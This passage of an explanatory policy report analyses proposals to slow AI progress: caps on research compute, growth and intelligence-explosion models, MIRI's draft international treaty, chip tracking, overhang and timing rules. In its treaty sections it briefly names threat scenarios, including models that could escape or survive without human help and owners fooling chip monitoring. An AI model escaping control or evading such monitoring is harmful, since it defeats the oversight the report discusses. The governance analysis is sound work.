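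Some well-known models can't represent a sudden cut this way. Epoch AI's GATE, a model of AI development and the wider economy, multiplies all the compute ever used for training by the efficiency of current algorithms. In the model, each new algorithm therefore improves even training runs that finished years ago. This matters little while compute grows rapidly, because most of the total is recent, but after a large cut the model understates the slowdown.

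### A forecast based on compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues examined the effect of compute growth slowing for ordinary commercial reasons. They measured capability by time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR had found that this time horizon doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In the main version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues left out labour and assumed that compute limits algorithmic research. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of research compute.

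The derivation requires that time horizon depend on effective compute in the same way at every scale. To test this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share the same algorithms. After they allowed for differences between families and tests, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The figure rose to 95% when they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. This supports the assumption, although they tested only two families and the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models.

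The forecast combines OpenAI's tax filings with Epoch AI's data to estimate OpenAI's compute since 2018, and uses the company's own projections up to 2030. In these projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. The model therefore predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the slowdown delays the same milestone by seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

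Time horizons have since grown faster than either path. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four months. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) reports that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. At one doubling every four months, 16 hours would become a working month of about 167 hours in around 14 months, or by mid-2027. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so confirming this will be difficult.

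The forecast slowdown could still happen, since OpenAI's projected compute growth does not fall until 2028. But the recent acceleration is hard to explain with the proportional rule, because frontier training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year without accelerating. Either laboratories have increased experimental compute much faster than training compute, or better methods and AI assistance have contributed more than the model allows.

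### Can researchers replace compute?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute limits research, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without any more chips. Tom Davidson argues against this assumption in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts with an equation that economists use for factories, and applies it to AI research:

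R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. At ρ = 0 the equation becomes the earlier one with both exponents at 0.5, and research can accelerate without limit if labour does. When ρ is below zero, compute puts a ceiling on how much research can accelerate, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. The second column below gives Davidson's ceilings. The other two apply the 15% cap to his equation, first with labour at its present level and then with a thousand times as much.

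| ρ | Highest possible speed-up from labour alone | Slowdown from the cap today | Slowdown from the cap with 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| −0.2 | 32× | 2.2× | 3.3× |
| −0.4 | 6× | 2.3× | 4.0× |
| −1 | 2× | 2.6× | 4.3× |

Estimates from other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a figure of −0.4, from American manufacturing, to argue that a software explosion would soon end. Davidson thinks such figures are a poor guide because they come from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas AI could increase research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that AI would progress six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

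Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that the number of these stays fixed as algorithms improve. Davidson points out that this number has fallen for ten years, because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and yet algorithms have kept improving. This shows that laboratories can learn from experiments that are smaller relative to the largest models, but not that they could do so indefinitely. Gundlach found that important methods help only at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that they could.

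Davidson concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, so limited compute would hardly slow an explosion early on but might well slow it later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

The lower ρ is, the more compute limits research, which makes an explosion less likely but a cap more effective against one. At ρ = −0.4, the cap would lower the ceiling from about six times today's speed to 1.3 times. Near ρ = 0, where an explosion is most plausible, the cap only halves the pace. The table understates the cap's effect once AI systems do the research, because the cap also covers the chips they run on. If it also cut the number of these systems 4.3-fold, research would slow 4.3-fold at any value of ρ. In practice the slowdown would be smaller, because copies working in parallel duplicate some of one another's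 work.

### How strong the feedback is

Automating all AI research would not by itself cause an intelligence explosion, because progress could still slow if new ideas got harder to find faster than AI systems improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore examines when progress would keep accelerating without more chips, people or other outside inputs.

Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce better AI systems that help with the search. The paper expresses each effect as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In the notation used here, the first effect is 1 − β. If the second is f, progress accelerates by itself when

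(1 − β) + f > 1, or f > β.

If β = 0.5, doubling algorithmic efficiency would have to raise research effort by more than 41% (2^0.5 = 1.41) just by making AI more useful.

Cunningham, the paper's lead author, and his colleagues calibrated this condition using Epoch AI's index of general capability. They found that it holds only if a one-point gain on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The feedback is therefore probably too weak at present, but it has been getting stronger. The index may be a poor measure of the skills that matter in research. AI systems could also get much better at optimising training code while remaining poor at choosing what to investigate, which would make people with good research judgement the bottleneck.

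Below the threshold, rapid progress needs a growing supply of compute, so a fixed limit on research compute would make progress slower and slower. Above it, progress would still accelerate under a fixed limit, but later. In Gan's calculation, the delay from a cap on the share depends only on accumulated effort, however much AI increases research productivity. Stronger feedback mainly brings the explosion closer. At threefold compute growth, the cap would delay an explosion that is one year away by eight months, and one that is two years away by twelve months.

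Feedback also determines where the extra time falls. Suppose the first part of an explosion takes twelve months and the last part takes two. Halving the pace adds twelve months to the first part and only two to the last. The AI Futures Project would prefer most of the extra time to come near the end, because AI systems are more dangerous then and could also help more with safety research. It therefore considers a different rule, under which companies could use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research. This rule would have little effect while progress is slow and much more when it is fast. It is a stricter version of the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants.

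### What could make the year disappear

The compute exponent does not affect the longest possible delay, but it does affect the delay to nearer milestones. A milestone due in two years would be delayed by six months with an exponent of 0.2 and by 15 months with an exponent of 1. If research needed no compute, the cap would not slow research, though it would still shrink training runs. Barnett's finding that many discoveries needed few chips suggests a fairly low exponent, though his data leave out failed experiments.

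Cheating would also shorten the delay. If the 6% error means six percentage points of total compute, a company could use 21% for capability research while reporting 15%. A milestone due in two years would then slip by nine months instead of twelve. Legitimate safety research can have a similar effect when it also improves capabilities. In its August example, the AI Futures Project assumed that using a quarter of a company's compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research.

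The cap could also affect how much money the company has to buy chips. In Larsen and Dean's example, the compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51% of the total. If customers pay for it, the company can buy more chips, and 15% of a larger total is more research compute. If this raised annual growth in compute from 3× to 4×, the longest possible delay would fall from 16 months to 13. Growth could instead slow, and the delay lengthen, if investors mainly pay for the prospect of much better models and lose interest when these take longer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and GATE both include a loop from economic output back to investment in compute, but the simple calculation of a one-year delay takes compute growth as given.

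Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a rule that delayed only training runs would be weaker still, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

### Does slower research make AI safer?

Gan models the value of a delay using one laboratory that divides its compute among capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). The risk figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that surpasses the best experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time.

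Some of the danger comes from each month a capable, poorly understood model is in use, and some comes from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the first kind of danger and leaves the second unchanged. It helps only if safety research makes enough progress in the extra time.

A company can take extra compute for safety research from capability research or from customers. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers and spending it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, without delaying any capability. Of the rules Gan tested that could also slow capability research, the best lowered that chance by less than one further percentage point. This seriously challenges the case for the cap, because it implies that a company could get most of the benefit by doing more safety research without slowing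 capability research.

The result depends on how much customers are allowed to lose, which in the baseline is about two months' worth of services. If they are allowed to lose more, each further cut hurts them more, and slowing capability research becomes the better option. It is also the better option if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute. Gan notes that one frontier laboratory's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. All the probabilities are calculated from assumed risks, so they can be used to compare policies but not to estimate the danger.

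### Letting policy respond

Most of these models treat policy as an external input. The modeller lowers the share of research compute on a chosen date and calculates the delay. In reality, governments and companies would tighten or abandon a cap in response to accidents, new capabilities and rivals. Lifland distinguishes unconditional limits, such as a 10% cap throughout, from conditional ones that apply only after a test or risk assessment justifies them.

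The Institute for Progress, or IFP, favours a conditional rule. It would specify in advance which automated research activities pose severe risks, and would shift a company's compute to uses such as serving customers only if the company crossed a threshold. Such a rule avoids slowing down for a danger that never appears, but the later a cap begins, the less it delays an explosion. In the table of delays, at threefold growth in compute, a cap that begins two years before an explosion delays it by twelve months, compared with eight months for a cap that begins one year before and five months for one that begins six months before.

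The AI Futures Project would eventually replace fixed shares with a ceiling on risk, for example 1% a month for each company. Outside assessors would estimate the risk, and a company that exceeded the ceiling would have to slow down or add safeguards. Policy would then follow progress closely, but companies would have strong reasons to persuade the assessors that their models were safe. Gan also cites a 2026 model by Koh and Sanguanmoo in which a regulator adjusts a speed limit as a firm learns about the danger, partly from building and partly from waiting.

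Rivals are harder to include. Gan represents them by letting no capability arrive more than 12 months late. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a race model in which the rival also makes choices, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Two players each decide whether to race or pause, based on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, how bad losing control of AI would be, and whether the prize exists at all. There are four possible outcomes: both pause, both race, both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses and the follower sprints to catch up. According to the column, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not when it loses access to chips.

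That finding is a reason not to rely on export controls to make an American cap safe, though it may depend on assuming that the follower can advance by itself. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who ride close behind the leader to save effort. A follower of that kind can't advance far alone, whatever it thinks of the danger.

The cap is still a proposal, made in response to AI systems that had already begun to speed up AI research. If companies adopted it, it would affect the pace of progress and give customers a much larger share of compute. In these models, a fixed percentage cap would not lower the eventual level of capability as long as companies could keep buying chips.

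## A proposed international halt, and how long it would stay possible

A percentage cap on research compute would delay the most capable AI systems by about a year, if the growth models are right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt that could last for decades. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

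### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition, which other countries would join willingly or under pressure such as sanctions. The coalition would stop the training of more capable general models until certain conditions were met, including years of success in solving alignment problems. People could keep using existing models. Aaron Scher also made the 60× estimate of catch-up progress.

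| Part | Limit | How the coalition would check it |
|---|---|---|
| New models | No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and approval for any above 10²² | Inspectors see the code and data before the run |
| Existing models | No further training above 10²³ FLOP | Monitoring of the chips |
| Chip clusters | Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a registered facility | Site visits and a register updated every 90 days |
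| Chip production | New chips go only to places the coalition can monitor | Tracking from the factories onwards |
| Research | No work on more capable general AI, or on ways to defeat the monitoring | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies |

The limits on training and on chips work together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At their theoretical maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the larger run would take five years. Anyone who wanted to break the training limit in a reasonable time would therefore need a bigger cluster, which the coalition would be looking for.

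The upper threshold is a tenth of the European one and about a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict the size at which a model becomes dangerous and they wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms have probably used up some of that margin. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 achieves what took 3 × 10²⁴ when MIRI published the draft.

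Countries would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into registered facilities. A run between the two thresholds would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. The two governments would sit on an executive council, each with a veto. The head of a technical body below the council could change a threshold immediately to deal with a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The European Commission, by comparison, had not changed its threshold two years after the AI Act set it.

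Arms control offers precedents for much of this. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such precedents show only that governments can agree to similar measures, not that the measures would work for AI. The convention against biological weapons is less encouraging. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that it had no effective verification system, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for many years despite it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.

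### Why the draft restricts research

Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think limits on compute would soon fail without such restrictions. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so does the size of the largest cluster that people can safely own without monitoring. A threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. The coalition would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were feasible.

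Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals roughly two years of average progress. Inspectors who had planned for a steady decline might have very little warning of another such change. A new approach to AI that needed few specialised chips would be a bigger problem, because the agreement relies on finding chips.

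Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so a government could conceivably keep track of them. But a research team is much easier to hide than a data centre. Carlsmith believes that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere would be frightening in itself. He expects a well-designed agreement on compute to last at least a few years and possibly longer, but he seriously doubts it would last for decades.

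Those doubts follow from how quickly algorithms improve. A secret project with a tenth of the leading laboratories' compute would reach the level at which they had stopped in about two years if algorithms improved 3× a year, or in one year at 10×. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, because there would be fewer researchers and they would have fewer chips for experiments. Even so, secret research would have to be much slower than today's research for a halt to last 20 years.

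### Would the United States and China want to comply?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in their determinist essay that competition leaves countries no real choice about a technology like AI. Carlsmith uses an example to show that whether countries have a choice depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

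If the rival is racing, the country should race too, because racing lowers the risk and lets it shape what follows. If the rival is holding back, the choice is closer. With extinction valued at 0 and winning the race at 1, racing is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0.9 times the value of a world that neither side dominates. Holding back is therefore better if the country values such a world more than about 56% as much as winning.

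In that case each side wants to do whatever the other does, and a credible agreement could move both from racing to restraint. But both governments have to believe in the danger, because one that considers extinction very unlikely will usually prefer to race regardless of what its rival does. Scher and colleagues admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

They also estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

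Another difficulty is that inspectors from each country would examine the other's training code and data. The country with better methods would have more to lose, and Carlsmith thinks that country's security services would find inspections very hard to accept, since the rival could use what it learned in a secret project. A complete ban on new training would reveal less, but it would make it difficult to approve safer systems later.

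### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, lists 15 developments that could make a halt much harder or impossible. He sorts them into four groups and rates how difficult each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Owners find ways to fool the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | none |
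| Training thresholds | none | Developers can train one model across many small sites, or limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving, or new methods make training compute matter less |
| Dangerous models | none | none | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody enforces the rules | The public comes to depend on AI, or relations between states change | none |

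Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause such harm itself or substantially help to build another model that can. By his account, eight of the other 14 developments could lead directly to someone training such a model. The developments can also reinforce one another. If many chips are missing, for instance, better algorithms become more dangerous because they can be used secretly in more places. Inspectors then have to search more places, including military sites. That makes states more likely to refuse inspections, and without inspections more chips go missing.

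A halt would be much harder to enforce once the first dangerous model had been trained. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips can run it, so a coalition that had only been looking for large clusters would have to control small ones as well. Deleting the model would offer little reassurance, because nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

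Algorithms are hard to control because they are ideas. Once researchers publish a better training method, no government can make them forget it, and copying it costs almost nothing. But AI chips are expensive physical objects, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best ones, using memory and lithography machines that also come from only a few suppliers. Barnett therefore thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. He still rates a loss of control over production as difficult to reverse. Tracking is relatively easy only because production is concentrated, and governments could not easily concentrate it again if it spread to many countries.

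Some chips are already missing. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally, enough for more than 40,000 clusters of the largest size that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored. Chinese authorities may know where many of these chips are, but other governments would have to rely on what those authorities told them.

Barnett's ratings are one researcher's judgement, and MIRI had decided that a halt was necessary before he made them. A few look doubtful. For example, he rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, but Anthropic's stock-market listing in November gave many more people a financial reason to oppose a halt. His ratings for algorithms and released models are much easier to accept because both are information that anyone can copy.

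He sees no clear point of no return for any of these developments, so he recommends starting early on measures that cost fairly little. New chips could be made to work only if they report their location. Small customers could rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres. Governments could place resident inspectors in AI companies, as the United States does at nuclear power plants. The American rule of November 2026 may work against one of these aims, because it makes renting harder for Chinese companies and so gives China another reason to build up its own chip production.

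### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built businesses and habits around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive.

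Amodei mentions the dilemma in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* to explain why Anthropic did not ask for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take or how to test for them. Amodei feared that laws written then would require a lot of useless work and miss the real dangers. He had seen this problem in Anthropic's own safety policy, where he thinks following a fixed list of requirements could easily put 95% of the effort into things that matter little. A legislature also takes much longer to rewrite a law than a company takes to rewrite its policy. Anthropic therefore supported laws such as SB 53, which mainly require disclosure.

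By June 2026, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity. He proposed that outside experts test the largest models and that the government be able to block unsafe ones, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. He added that AI might require more aggressive measures "perhaps relatively soon", but advised governments not to act before the evidence justified it. Three months later he called for a slowdown. If someone so close to the technology can change his advice that quickly, a legislature that needs years to pass a law has little hope of timing it well.

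In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes the economy grow faster but may turn out to be harmful. Society learns over time whether it is, and some of the damage may be irreversible. In this model, the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as fears of harm recede. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly.

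Suppose, for example, that a technology would bring benefits worth 10 in its first year but has a one-in-five chance of causing permanent damage worth 100. If a year's delay would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting gives up benefits worth 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If the technology were three times as powerful, with three times the benefits and possible damage, waiting would give up 30 and avoid an expected loss of 60. The net gain from waiting would also triple, from 10 to 30.

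This argument assumes that people learn about a technology's harms as time passes, even without using it. If they learn mainly by using it, they learn less from a delay, and a small trial may be better than none. Also, Acemoglu and Lensman consider how quickly an economy adopts a technology, whereas MIRI's treaty would stop companies from creating it. The difference between adoption and creation matters less for a model that could escape or that thieves could copy, because training it may then be the irreversible step.

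### The case for waiting

An early halt could use up political support that governments will need later. If they stop AI while most people see little danger and nothing bad happens, voters may conclude that the warnings were false. Carlsmith worries that a badly designed restriction could cause such a backlash without making anyone safer. Support for a halt may also grow on its own. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* describes how public anger over various harms could make it politically risky to side with AI companies, until even a treaty with China becomes a realistic proposal. But Barnett expects people to become more dependent on AI over the same period, so later governments could face more fear of AI and more opposition to giving it up.

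Restrictions can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep selling models they had trained before the halt, while no newcomer could lawfully train one of the same size. Le Pogam's complaint that pacing rules would shut out newcomers therefore applies even more to a halt. By contrast, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* notes that a cap on each company's research compute restricts only the leaders, so smaller competitors can catch up.

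A halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom concludes that a pause of more than a few years is generally not in their interest, even if the initial risk of catastrophe is very high, because the value of waiting depends on how quickly the risk falls. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would benefit people alive today only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points.

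Carlsmith objects to leaving out future generations. For humanity as a whole, he considers a different harm from waiting, a 0.1% chance each year that something other than AI destroys civilisation. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 percentage points. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily achieve this, because researchers would begin with the easiest safety problems. In a halt of several decades, each additional year would have to cut the risk by the same amount, even as the easiest problems ran out.

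### Two models of overhang

A halt may also lead to faster progress when it ends, because of the overhang that builds up in the meantime. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* sets out two simple models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a pause of two years delays everything after it by two years. In the other, laboratories catch up with where they would have been. Suppose that training compute starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year, and that a law freezes it for the first two years:

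| End of year | No freeze | Progress resumes at its old rate | Laboratories catch up within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 125 | 5 | 125 |
| 4 | 625 | 25 | 625 |

In the catch-up model, the law delays progress, but three years of growth then happen in one year. Society would have less time to adapt to each new level of capability than without the law.

AI Impacts expects an outcome somewhere in between and doubts a full catch-up for several reasons. Engineers learn from each training run how to carry out the next one, so a sudden hundredfold increase in compute would probably waste much of it. New models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips, and laboratories would have had less of this money during a freeze. If a restriction lasted for years, lower demand would probably slow chip development too. However, if gw's account is right,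 OpenAI's recent acceleration in pre-training may be a case of substantial catch-up after two years of little progress.

An overhang causes trouble only if the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it. A cap might end suddenly if it expires, a court strikes it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. AI Impacts suggests that lawmakers decide in advance what will follow a cap, and perhaps let the cap rise gradually.

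MIRI's treaty would limit the overhang in algorithms by restricting research, but it would let factories keep making chips. If the total computing power of chips sold each year kept growing 2.5× annually, it would be almost 100 times larger after five years. A country that then left the agreement could quickly train far larger models than before. Growth would probably be slower, since nobody would need chips for new frontier models. Scher and colleagues accept some of this danger so that people can keep using AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of enforcement to deter countries from leaving.

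Gloor (2023), in *Why I'm in favor of immediate action in compute governance*, considers an argument for letting training compute grow now. It rises quickly while companies are increasing their budgets, but once they reach the most they are willing to spend, it rises only as fast as chips get cheaper and the economy grows. A fivefold increase would then take four years instead of one, at the 1.49× yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured. If dangerous systems arrive in that slower phase, people will have more time to respond to each improvement. But the argument fails if they arrive while budgets are still growing, and Gloor himself wants immediate restrictions.

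### Saving restrictions for a critical period

Safety research is probably most productive shortly before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can study systems similar to the dangerous ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* calls this period a critical window and argues that slowing down then is far more useful than pausing earlier.

In the example of the two-year freeze, suppose the critical window runs from 25 to 125 units of training compute, and laboratories would pass through it in 12 months without a freeze. If the freeze comes before the window and progress then resumes at its old rate, they still take 12 months. If they catch up with the original trend at a steady rate within a year, they take only four. An early freeze therefore doesn't lengthen the window, and it may shorten it. If the law instead left training alone until it reached 25 units and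 then halved the rate of growth, laboratories would spend 24 months in the window.

This is a strong argument against a short, early pause, such as the six-month one that an open letter proposed in 2023. It is weaker against MIRI's plan, because a halt that lasts until alignment is solved would not end before the critical window. The essay also concedes that nobody may recognise the window even while inside it, and that a complete pause could still be right if danger appears abruptly or if nothing measurable gives warning of it. Barnett thinks that no reliable indicator exists now, so the main disagreement with the essay is about whether anyone will see the danger coming.

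### Three rules for timing

Governments could halt AI development now, prepare now and act when an agreed trigger is met, or act once there is evidence of harm. Each option depends on different beliefs about how technology and governance affect each other.

| Rule | What governments do first | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | Stop large training runs and frontier research | Danger could come without warning, and rivals will comply for as long as necessary |
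| Prepare, then act on a trigger | Track chips, test models and agree on the rules | Some measurement gives warning, and governments respond faster than AI advances |
| Act after harm | Collect information | The first harms are survivable, and control is still possible afterwards |

Acting now has the main attraction of depending less on forecasts than the other options do, but it requires the most faith in institutions. Two rival states would have to limit AI capabilities for years, despite commercial and military pressure, and also stop the rest of the world from exceeding that limit. The halts that AI companies imposed on themselves in 2026 lasted only weeks.

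Waiting for harm is a reasonable rule for dangers that appear gradually and can be undone, and governments have dealt with most technologies this way. Anthropic's approach up to 2026 came fairly close to it, although the company also supported export controls and laws that would help governments respond faster later. The weakness of waiting is that laws can come too late. Amodei himself writes that Congress can take several years to act. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, even a two-year delay would mean that a law took effect when effective compute was 225 times greater than when the law was written. That might be tolerable for online fraud, but not for a model that nobody can withdraw.

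Carlsmith favours the middle course, which he calls "building the brakes". It could include circuit-breakers that would slow research automatically, without a vote, as soon as some measurement passed a limit. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure frontier capabilities regularly and adjust the limits on companies' compute accordingly. But such triggers depend on good tests, and Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Critics also fear that a government with the power to slow AI would use it unnecessarily.

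The middle course makes the most sense, as long as preparation includes the steps that governments cannot take later. Testing can improve over time, and lawmakers can revise a trigger, but untracked chips become harder to find every year. Governments that want to keep the option of a halt should therefore start tracking chips now, even if they never expect to call one. The option would still weaken with time, because tracking would not stop algorithms from improving.

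MIRI's draft treaty was a response to rapid progress in AI, and so far it is only a proposal. Without some such agreement, chips will probably spread to more countries and companies will keep training larger models, though high costs or scarce electricity may slow them. If countries adopted the treaty and obeyed it, it would limit how capable AI becomes for as long as it lasted. It would also steer research towards narrow systems that the draft allows, such as medical tools and self-driving cars.
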